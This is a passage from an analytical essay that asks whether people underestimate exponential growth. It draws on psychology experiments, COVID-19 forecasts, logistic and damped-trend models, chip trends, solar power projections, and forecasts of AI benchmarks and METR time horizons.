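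The chart experiments also suggest that higher forecasts don't necessarily make people more cautious. Romano's logarithmic group predicted more deaths than the linear group but was less worried. It more strongly supported keeping businesses closed, yet wanted them to reopen sooner. Romano and colleagues had not expected all of these results. They suggest the flatter-looking logarithmic curve reassured people that the crisis would soon end. Podkul and colleagues cite a study by Sevi and others that found the choice of scale made no difference to support for confinement.

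The claim that exponential growth bias misled governments has the weakest support. Lammers and colleagues use Trump as an example because he kept referring to the low number of early infections. But a president may quote a low number because he misunderstands growth, wants to reassure voters, or thinks a lockdown would do more harm than the disease. Hutzler's team also says politicians underestimated the pandemic. None of these experiments tested politicians, and governments could consult epidemiologists who calculated the growth for them.

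A systematic review of this research was under way by 2022. In *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022), Berg, Lungu and colleagues reported that they had found 365 publications and selected about a dozen studies. They planned to examine the consequences of the bias and ways to reduce it, and to submit the results in June 2023, but the finished review doesn't seem to have appeared. Their plan defined the bias as a tendency to "linearize exponential functions", which assumes that the mistaken curve is straight.

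### How well experts and the public forecast the pandemic

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and one virologist. Each participant made four forecasts for the end of the year and, for each forecast, gave a range they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the true value. The true value should therefore have fallen outside about a quarter of the ranges.

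| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that missed | Public's ranges that missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 64% | 90% |
| Infections in the UK | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 60% | 92% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 43% | 80% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 58% | 90% |

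The experts did much better than the public, but they still expected fewer than half the deaths that occurred and were far too sure of their forecasts. Skill with numbers explains only part of their advantage. The quarter of the public with the highest numeracy test scores expected 25,000 deaths and 800,000 infections, and the true figures also fell outside their ranges most of the time.

The public's other answers suggest that exponential growth bias was not the only reason for the low forecasts. People expected far too few infections and far too many deaths per infection. Someone who knew only about confirmed cases would make both mistakes, because many infected people never took a test. The outcome also depended on lockdowns and a second wave, so nobody could have calculated it in April by compounding a steady growth rate.

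Short-term forecasts are a better test. Recchia and colleagues describe an American survey from 16 and 17 March 2020, in which 18 experts in infectious disease modelling predicted the number of reported cases later that month. Their combined forecast gave an 80 per cent chance of between 7,061 and 24,180 cases on 22 March, but there were 33,404. For 29 March the range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the actual number was 139,061, higher than 15 of the 18 experts had thought plausible. People who work with exponential growth professionally had underestimated it over a period of less than two weeks. However, their range for American deaths by the end of the year, from 195,000 to 1.2 million, contained the eventual total of about 380,000.

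*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarizes two studies of short-term COVID-19 forecasts, one in Germany and Poland and the other in the United Kingdom. In both, people tended to predict cases better than the mathematical models did, but a combination of models predicted deaths better than people did.

Experts can also overestimate growth. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which found that only 37 per cent came within 50 per cent of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven best-case forecasts predicted more deaths than occurred.

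## When expecting growth to slow is not a mistake

Two people hear that a disease has 1,000 cases, doubling every three days, and both predict 100,000 cases in a month. One of them tried to double 1,000 ten times in her head and lost track. The other got the right figure, about a million, and then lowered it because he expects the government to close the schools. Only she miscalculated exponential growth, though someone who saw only their answers might call them both linear thinkers. He doubts that the growth will stay exponential, and if he is wrong, it is because he misjudged what the government would do or how the disease would spread.

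In experiments on exponential growth bias, growth is assumed to continue, so a low forecast is a mistake. Outside the laboratory, a low forecast may be sensible if growth often slows down.

### Growth with a ceiling

The usual model of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve. Its growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has used up. At a tenth of the ceiling, the quantity grows at nine-tenths of its original rate, and at half the ceiling it grows at half that rate. If a quantity starts at *N*₀, has a ceiling of *K*, and would double every *T* years without any limit, its value after *t* years is

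*N*(*t*) = *K* / [1 + (*K*/*N*₀ − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*T*)].

The table compares an exponential curve with two logistic curves, all starting at 1.

| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

After five doubling times, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is 3 per cent below the exponential, but after fifteen the exponential is 34 times as high. A logistic curve falls short of the exponential by almost exactly the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. So if measurements can be off by 10 per cent, the shortfall is smaller than the possible error until the quantity reaches about a tenth of its ceiling.

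Even then, the bend is easy to mistake for slightly slower exponential growth. An exponential curve with a doubling time 2.5 per cent longer matches the lower logistic curve at the start and after seven doubling times, and differs from it by at most 6 per cent in between.

Estimating the ceiling from early data is harder still. Three exact readings at equal intervals determine a logistic curve. On the curve with a ceiling of 1,000, the readings at the start, after three doubling times and after six are about 1, 7.9 and 60. If the last reading is 5 per cent too low, the calculated ceiling drops to 467. If it's 4 per cent too high, the ceiling rises to about 6,000, and at 5 per cent too high the calculation gives no ceiling. More readings would average out some of the noise, but early readings contain hardly any information about the ceiling.

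*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* describes about 35,000 fits to simulated data. Its rule of thumb for estimating the error assumes that the data cover at least half the curve and that each point is accurate to better than 10 per cent. But a quantity at half its ceiling has only one doubling left, so by then most of the growth people wanted to forecast has already happened.

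*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) describes two situations in which forecasters can predict better. If they know the curve is symmetric, they can wait until the yearly increase peaks and double the level at that point to estimate the ceiling. In other cases they know the ceiling from another source. A disease, for example, can't infect more people than there are in the population. Prediction then becomes reliable once the quantity passes about a third of the ceiling.

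Even a rough estimate of the ceiling helps a lot. Doubling the ceiling delays the slowdown by only one doubling time, so a forecaster who knows the ceiling to within a factor of two can date the slowdown to within about one doubling time. In the example with three readings, an error of a few per cent in one reading caused a far larger forecasting error.

Real growth need not follow a logistic curve either. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue that no one can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic that is still spreading. The problem persisted even in simulated data without errors, and larger data sets didn't necessarily help.

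AI researchers are having a similar dispute about a chart by the research organization METR. It shows each AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-4 this was about four minutes. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) finds that an S-shaped curve fits better than an exponential one, and predicts a plateau in the near future. However, it acknowledges that the comparison with METR's own curve isn't rigorous, because the S-shaped curve has more adjustable numbers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which criticizes METR's chart on other grounds, still describes the increase as exponential up to the last data point, for Claude Mythos in May 2026. That was only three months after the prediction of a plateau, which is too soon to refute it.

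### Growth that might stop at any time

Growth can also end abruptly, for instance when the money runs out. Suppose a quantity has time to double ten times, but before each doubling there is a 10 per cent chance that growth stops for good. The chance of at least six doublings is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, and the chance of at least seven is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. The median outcome is therefore six doublings, a 64-fold rise, compared with a 1,024-fold rise if all ten doublings happen.

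| Chance of stopping before each doubling | Median rise | Average rise | Chance of all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024-fold | 1,024-fold | 100% |
| 5% | 1,024-fold | 647-fold | 60% |
| 10% | 64-fold | 402-fold | 35% |
| 20% | 8-fold | 146-fold | 11% |

A forecaster who answers 64 here understands doubling but thinks that each further doubling is only 90 per cent likely. In a laboratory where the right answer is 1,024, she would count as badly biased. Her answer is 6 per cent of the right one, which would put her in the lowest group in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment. In the formula with a shrunken exponent, her β is 0.6, slightly higher than that of the median participants who predicted real COVID-19 cases for Banerjee and colleagues. A modest doubt about whether the growth would last could therefore produce answers much like those participants gave.

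In this example, all ten doublings still happen 35 per cent of the time, which makes 1,024 the most likely single outcome, and the average is 402. Someone who predicts 64 and dismisses 1,024 as absurd has misjudged how likely it is, even if 64 is the right median. Few of the experiments could detect this mistake, because participants in most of them gave a single number rather than probabilities for a range of outcomes.

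Business forecasters build a similar doubt into their formulas. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, modified a standard method that extends a trend in a straight line. If the current level is *S* and the trend adds *b* per period, their forecast for *m* periods ahead is

*S* + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*m*) × *b*.

With φ = 1 the forecast is a straight line, and with a smaller φ it flattens out. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, interprets φ as a sign of how long trends last, with an average run of φ/(1 − φ) periods. For φ = 0.9 this is nine periods, which is also the average number of doublings before growth stops if the chance of stopping is 10 per cent each period and there is no time limit. Applied to the logarithm of a quantity that has been doubling every period, the formula predicts 5.9 doublings over ten periods, or a 58-fold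 rise, which is close to the median of 64.

Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on 1,001 real series, including company sales, national economic statistics and population figures. They fitted it to the earlier part of each series and forecast the rest. The average error was 16.2 per cent with damping and 18.1 per cent with straight lines. The difference was small one period ahead (8.3 against 8.7 per cent) but larger eighteen periods ahead (21.7 against 24.8).

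In these series, straight-line forecasts were typically too high at long range. Linear extrapolation seems to overestimate growth slightly in ordinary business data, whereas Kurzweil warns that it underestimates growth.

Damping every trend is also a mistake. A rival system that did so produced forecasts well below the data when the trend was strong. Gardner and McKenzie let the data determine the damping parameter φ, and in a smaller sample their method damped only about a fifth of the yearly series, most of which had strong trends. On a later set of 3,003 series, it damped 84 per cent. Nobody selected these series for rapid technological growth, so they show that slowing is common in business and economics, but not how common it is in computing.

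### Whether people damp trends for a good reason

People who forecast by eye also tend to predict that trends will weaken, placing their forecasts below a rising trend line and above a falling one. Psychologists call this trend damping. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 business students series that differed in trend, randomness and presentation on the graph. The trend affected the students' forecasts quite differently from those of simple regression, the standard method of fitting a line to past data. Lawrence and Makridakis thought damping reflected "a good deal of common sense".

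Damping could also result from a cruder habit, in which people anchor on the last value on the graph and then move too little in the direction of the trend. This would produce the same low forecasts for a rising series without the forecaster holding any belief about whether growth lasts.

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, separated the two explanations by testing gentle trends as well as steep ones. If people start from the last value and adjust too little, their forecasts will always fall short of the trend line, even when it's nearly flat. But if they expect a trend to resemble those they usually meet, they will overshoot when it is unusually gentle, which Harvey and Reimers called "anti-damping".

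In their first experiment, people imagined advising a company. They saw graphs of fifty past sales figures and clicked to predict the next eight. Among the 662 people in the analysis, forecasts were generally too low for curves that got steeper and too high for the curves that were flattening out most. Both errors were larger when the points were more scattered, which makes sense if people rely more on their expectations when the data are less clear. The same pattern appeared with straight lines in another experiment, which offered bonuses for accuracy. People's forecasts were too steep for gentle slopes and not steep enough for steep ones.

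These results are hard to explain by insufficient adjustment, but each participant saw twenty graphs and might have pulled every forecast towards the average of the others. People did give higher forecasts for the same curve when the other graphs were steeper. Harvey and Reimers therefore ran a third experiment in which each person saw only one graph. The 965 people in the analysis still damped the straight and steepening trends, and slightly overshot the flattening ones. They must have brought some of their expectations to the experiment, as the Israelis in Keren's study apparently did after years of high inflation.

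In the third experiment, forecasts were higher when the graph was labelled as profits than when it was labelled as losses. People may simply have been optimistic, or they may have expected managers to try to reduce the losses. The second explanation would mean that they considered what caused the numbers as well as the shape of the line.

Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to a world where growth usually levels off. Their experiments are good evidence against simple anchoring but weaker evidence for this conclusion, because nobody measured the trends participants had encountered in their lives. The idea that people are used to a certain steepness came from the same forecasts it was meant to explain. Some researchers also still support anchoring. In *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017) describe trend damping as insufficient adjustment from the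 average of recent values. This would not produce anti-damping either, unless people sometimes adjust too much.

In *Bars, lines and points* (2023), ten years after their experiments, Reimers and Harvey still listed trend damping among the well-documented biases of human forecasters. This doesn't contradict the case for damping, which can improve forecasts of real series on average and still make them worse in an experiment where the trend always continues.

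Adaptation can excuse only part of the errors in research on exponential growth bias. The steepest curve in the first experiment rose by about a third over the eight periods people had to forecast, whereas Wagenaar and Sagaria's pollution index rose 149-fold. The experimenters also told the Leiden students to assume the growth would continue, so expecting it to slow doesn't excuse their answers.

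### An epidemic that stopped being exponential

The first wave of COVID-19 in the United States shows how quickly the better method of forecasting can change. *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of confirmed cases on several dates. The table uses two of these counts at a time to project the count on a later date, assuming either constant percentage growth or the same number of new cases each day.

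| Numbers used | Date forecast | Exponential forecast | Straight-line forecast | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 on 1 March and 7,038 on 18 March | 30 March | 174,000 | 12,000 | 166,000 |
| 166,000 on 30 March and 248,000 on 2 April | 16 April | 1.6 million | 631,000 | 678,000 |

A linear forecast of case numbers would have been wrong by a factor of fourteen in March but only 7 per cent too low in April. Extending the exponential trend in April would have predicted more than twice the actual number. The doubling time of cases had grown from under three days to about two weeks.

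Fansher and colleagues asked people for forecasts at both stages. On 28 March, participants saw five weekly figures and predicted an average of 270,000 cases for 5 April. The actual number was 341,000, and about 78 per cent of participants guessed too low. Around 7 April, a second sample, about half of whom had also been in the first, predicted an average of 752,000 cases for 16 April, which was too high. Some large guesses pulled this average up, but the typical forecast was about right, with 51 per cent of people guessing too low.

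The participants may have kept drawing much the same sort of curve while the epidemic slowed until it matched, so they hadn't necessarily become better at predicting exponential growth in ten days. Fansher and colleagues suggest that the newer data were closer to a straight line, or that weeks of news about the virus had made people expect more growth.

No one could have known from the case numbers alone in March when the growth would slow. *Predicting the ultimate outcome of the COVID-19 outbreak in Italy* (2020) examines whether Italy's measures could turn exponential growth into logistic growth, as had happened in China. Without control, the epidemic would level off only after infecting the vast majority of the population. With effective measures, it would level off after far fewer infections. To predict which would happen, a forecaster had to judge what the government would do and whether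 it would work.

### Two trends in the same chips

Processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, once grew about as steadily as any quantity in computing. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3,800 megahertz in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace, desktop chips would have passed 600,000 megahertz by 2024. The fastest ones reached about 6,000, and only in short bursts.

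The number of transistors on a chip has kept growing. The engineer Gordon Moore pointed out the trend in 1965 and expected it to last at least ten years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022, an average of one doubling about every two years. Experts predicted the end of this growth many times. In the 1980s, for example, many doubted that manufacturers could use light to print features much smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. Manufacturers did it, partly by using light of shorter wavelengths.

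On a logarithmic chart drawn in 2004, clock speeds and transistor counts would both have looked like straight lines. The lines alone gave no reason to trust one trend more than the other, but anyone who distrusted all exponential growth would have been wrong about transistors for decades.

An engineer could have told them apart by looking at heat. A chip gives off more heat when it runs faster, but for years each generation of smaller transistors also needed a lower voltage, which kept the heat under control. By about 2005 manufacturers could hardly lower the voltage further, because the transistors would have leaked too much current. After that, faster clocks would have made the chips too hot. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and they used the extra ones to put several processors side by side.

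Kurzweil can fairly reply that his forecasts concern computing power per dollar, which continued to grow after clock speeds stalled. But he then needs to explain why it will keep growing like transistor counts rather than stall like clock speeds. His claim that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off is the right kind of argument for premise 3, that growth will continue. Readers can check it by asking what the next technology is, whether it works outside the laboratory, and who will pay for it. Psychologists' findings about how people misjudge compound interest don't help answer these questions, because those mistakes don't affect how small a transistor can get.

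Sceptics also need evidence about causes and limits, including the height of the ceiling, which the slogan that every exponential is really an S-curve leaves out. A quantity can double about nine more times before it reaches half of a ceiling set at a thousand times today's level, and about nineteen times if the ceiling is a million times today's level. With the higher ceiling, a sceptic who expects growth to slow soon will be wrong for a long time.

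## Whether technology forecasters make this error

Premise 2 of the argument against the sceptics is that people who doubt fast technological change are underestimating exponential growth. Published numerical forecasts provide a way to test this. A forecast can turn out too low because the forecaster extended the trend in a straight line, compounded it at too low a rate, or expected it to slow down. The shape of the forecast and the forecaster's stated reasons sometimes show which of these happened.

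### Solar power

Solar power forecasts are the best evidence for Kurzweil's claim. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. For years, its scenarios showed nearly constant annual additions of solar panels, while actual installations grew exponentially.

| Edition | Scenario | Average addition per year | Latest actual addition | Outcome |
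|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 gigawatts in 2024 | 10 to 11 gigawatts | about 7 gigawatts (2009) | Reached around the start of 2015 |
| 2017 | about 2,070 gigawatts in 2040 | 74 gigawatts | about 75 gigawatts (2016) | Passed by about 2025 |

The 2017 scenario is nearly a straight line. In 2024 installers added about 600 gigawatts, eight times the amount in that scenario. As late as 2021, the agency published a demanding path to net zero emissions in which additions reached 630 gigawatts a year by 2030. The industry almost reached that rate in 2024, six years early.

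Extending the exponential trend would also have given a poor forecast. Solar capacity grew from about 23 gigawatts at the end of 2009 to 180 at the end of 2014, doubling every 20 months. At that rate it would have reached about 11,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024, five times the actual figure of roughly 2,200. Adding about 40 gigawatts a year, as in 2014, would have brought it to 580, about a quarter of the actual figure. Capacity kept doubling, but the doubling time lengthened to nearly three years.

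The IEA replies to its critics that its scenarios are not forecasts. They show what would follow from policies that governments have adopted or announced, so additions can level off in a scenario because subsidies run out. This is a fair point about any single edition, but it's less convincing as an explanation of why edition after edition started from a higher level and then flattened out again. The agency also publishes five-year projections for renewable energy that it does call forecasts, and in 2022 it had to raise them by almost 30 per cent in one year.

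The IEA's solar scenarios were too low and nearly linear, as Kurzweil would predict. But they came from a computer model with assumptions about costs and policy, and such a model can compound growth. The analysts may have found a steep curve implausible and chosen cautious assumptions, or they may have taken the rule about existing policies too literally. Only the first explanation would resemble the intuition Kurzweil describes.

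### Contests on AI benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest to forecast how well AI systems would do on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money. The best score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, was then 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022, and the result was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57 per cent and the result was about 68. AI systems also improved a little faster than expected at recognizing actions in videos, but more slowly than expected at classifying images altered to fool them.

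The MATH forecast was far too low, but it was much closer to exponential growth than to a straight line. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7 per cent after the first year and about 52 per cent by June 2025. Equal yearly steps from 6.9 to 52 would have put the first-year score at 18 per cent, while growth by a constant percentage would have put it at 11.

The forecasters missed a jump. Google published the model that scored 50.3 per cent on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was about 7 per cent, and the same forecast would have been too high. Neither a straight line nor an exponential curve through the earlier scores would have predicted the jump.

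Steinhardt himself had found the forecasts surprisingly optimistic. He registered his own forecasts for the following year, listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each would add. In June 2023 he proved slightly too optimistic about MATH and somewhat too pessimistic about MMLU, with both results well within his range. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

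The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has found the same tendency in larger groups. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of forecasting on general questions. Both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. Hadshar describes the tournament in a post written with the Institute.

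A more recent example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In late 2025 the Institute asked its panel to forecast how AI systems would perform on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

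The miss looks less dramatic when counted in problems. According to a reader's comment, the set had only 15, and the best models had each solved one. The experts therefore expected about two solutions in 2026 and five in 2030, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Their forecast is close to a straight line. However, a score can't rise above 100 per cent, so exponential growth isn't the right model for a benchmark over many years either. A straight line may be a reasonable guess for the middle of the range.

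Forecasters who already expect fast progress do better at forecasting benchmarks, but not at forecasting everything. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
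| RE-Bench, research problems in machine learning (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to software | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
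| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly right about two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue the most. Many of those who explained their revenue forecast had extrapolated from revenue doubling or tripling each year, so their reasoning was exponential but their growth rate was too low.

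Epoch AI also compared people who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be chance. If people who doubt rapid change were especially bad at judging growth, the second group should have done worse.

### METR's time horizon

A measure without a ceiling is more useful for studying how people extrapolate, and METR's time horizon is the best known for AI. METR pays skilled programmers to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each AI model several attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes people a time *t* is

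*P*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*],

where *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* describes how quickly its success falls off with longer tasks. The 80 per cent horizon is then *h* × (1/4)^(1/*k*), which is always shorter. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported.

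The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do. The time horizon also doesn't apply to all work. In a clarification that METR (2026) published, one of the measure's developers wrote that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

The measurements are also imprecise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be a statistical artifact. The newest models solve nearly all the tasks, so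 too few hard ones remain to show where the models fail. METR warns on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

The shortage of long tasks affects the 80 per cent horizon less, but better results on long tasks can still shift it, because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers and those results can make it steeper or flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes for that model. This was only two minutes longer than GPT-5's, although the model's 50 per cent horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's.

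Estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time are more uncertain because that success rate can be defined in different ways. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, uses one definition based on a task of average difficulty for its length and another based on a task picked at random. For one model, apparently Opus 4.5, the first definition gave a task length of about 110 minutes and the second about 5, whereas METR's own figure was 42. A statistician who works with METR used the second definition in his own statistical model and got values about twice as high as METR's.

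The same reanalysis fitted four growth curves to METR's data, and all four fitted about equally well. With steady exponential growth, AI reaches a 50 per cent horizon of one working month in about September 2028. With one form of accelerating growth it does so in November 2027, and with a curve that levels off it almost never does. METR rejects a levelling curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. These data neither refute nor support a forecast that growth will slow.

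### A forecast that fits both kinds of growth

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists forecast the longest 80 per cent horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public.

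A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining 8.4 months is 1.18 doublings, or one doubling every 7.1 months. That matches the seven months METR had given as the long-run doubling time in 2025, so a panellist could have reached 3.4 hours by sound exponential reasoning with that figure. But a straight line can give nearly the same answer, which makes it hard to tell from the forecast whether the experts reasoned linearly or exponentially.

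| Reasoning from 1.5 hours on 20 April | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line through GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025 | 2.6 hours |
| Straight line at today's pace, if the doubling time is 7 months | 2.7 hours |
| Exponential growth, doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| Straight line at today's pace, if the doubling time is 4.3 months | 3.5 hours |
| Exponential growth, doubling every 4.3 months | 5.8 hours |

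The doubling time of 4.3 months comes from the reanalysis of METR's data and is close to METR's recent estimate. Someone who knew the recent pace and extended it linearly would answer 3.5 hours, and someone who compounded correctly but used the older doubling time would answer 3.4 hours. So an error of this size over eight months can't show whether a person thinks linearly. The first row is only approximate because it mixes two versions of METR's tasks.

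On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its table with an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was above the public's forecast for the end of the year but slightly below the forecasts of the experts and superforecasters. It was still the newest model in the table in early September.

METR then released a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it includes much longer tasks and that some abilities continued to improve exponentially. A model needed a horizon only a tenth longer than Mythos Preview's to pass the experts' median forecast, so the forecast was very probably too low, though the change of tasks makes an exact comparison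 harder.

The Institute also asked the panel when a model would reach an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours. Each group's forecast for the end of 2026 implies one date for this if growth is exponential after that, and another if it is linear.

| Group | Date if its expected growth continues exponentially | Date if it continues in a straight line | The group's median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | autumn 2027 | autumn 2028 | 2030 |
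| Superforecasters | autumn 2027 | summer 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | end of 2027 | spring 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' answers fit a straight line, but experts and the public expected even slower progress. The medians for two questions may not describe any one person, so this doesn't prove that individual experts contradicted themselves. Still, linear extrapolation can't explain a date later than the one a straight line gives. The typical expert seems to have expected progress to slow down, or doubted that long tasks would be solved as easily as short ones.

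### Forecasts that were too high

Kurzweil has often erred in the opposite direction. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he made long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade both lists. They rated fewer than half of the predictions for 2009 true or mostly true, and more than half of those for 2019 plainly false. Kurzweil himself counted 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu, who graded more strictly, gave him about 7 per cent.

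Such grades depend heavily on how the grader reads vague predictions and whether they give credit for something that happened a few years late. Many of Kurzweil's misses were of that kind. For example, he expected people to dictate most of their texts by 2009 and to routinely wear displays in their glasses by 2019.

Kurzweil's numerical forecasts for computing are easier to judge. He expected a 1,000-dollar computer to perform about a trillion calculations a second in 2009, which was roughly right. For 2019 he predicted 20,000 trillion for 4,000 dollars, or 5,000 trillion per 1,000 dollars, which would have required about twelve doublings in ten years. The graphics chip in a 1,000-dollar computer performed around ten trillion ordinary calculations a second in 2019, only about three doublings above the 2009 level. Chips with special circuits for less precise arithmetic were faster but still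 fell far short of his forecast. Kurzweil assumed exponential growth but chose too short a doubling time.

The pioneers of AI were too optimistic without plotting any trend. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused such researchers of treating early successes as the first steps on a continuous path to the goal, like someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. If he was right, their reasoning was closer to linear extrapolation than to exponential, and it led them to expect too much.

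*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed faster-than-exponential growth, with each doubling taking less time than the last. A commenter on tdo's post read its curve as giving an 80 per cent horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. The measured value for Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes on METR's old tasks and apparently 42 on the newer ones, so the curve was six to nine times too high. The same commenter doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon in 2025, and none did, though Mythos Preview came close the following May.

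The gap is wider for work outside the benchmark. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their AI systems succeed at tasks their own staff give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from these data that the 80 per cent horizon in autumn 2026 was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He estimates that extrapolations of METR's chart were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and that the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than a hundred times too high.

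Naam's comparison is rough, because staff sometimes give AI unclear or impossible tasks, which he tries to correct for, and because an expert who knows a project works much faster than the contractors whose times METR uses. METR never claimed that its horizon measured such work. But a sceptic who expected benchmark scores to overstate what AI could do in an office made a sound prediction, even if they would have underestimated the scores.

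Forecasts of distant dates can't be checked yet, but people revise them both earlier and later. On Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general" AI, a system that can pass several specified tests, moved later between 2025 and 2026. If forecasters thought linearly about an exponentially improving technology, progress should keep exceeding their expectations, and their dates should generally move earlier.

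### Other reasons for low forecasts

Outdated data can cause as large an underestimate as bad reasoning. The survey's starting figure for AI revenue, 4.7 billion dollars, used a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about 6.4 billion. The median forecast of 16 billion assumed growth by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from 6.4 billion gives nearly 22 billion. In proportional terms, the outdated starting figure accounts for about half of the error and the forecasters' assumed growth rate for the rest.

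The forecast of METR's time horizon had the same weakness. Assuming a seven-month doubling time, someone starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April would predict 3.4 hours, but someone starting from the 3.1 hours published on 8 May would predict 6.7, nearly twice as much. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, many superforecasters at first answered the question about MATH as if the jump to 50 per cent hadn't happened. They considered a score above 55 per cent in 2024 very unlikely, although the record was already close to that.

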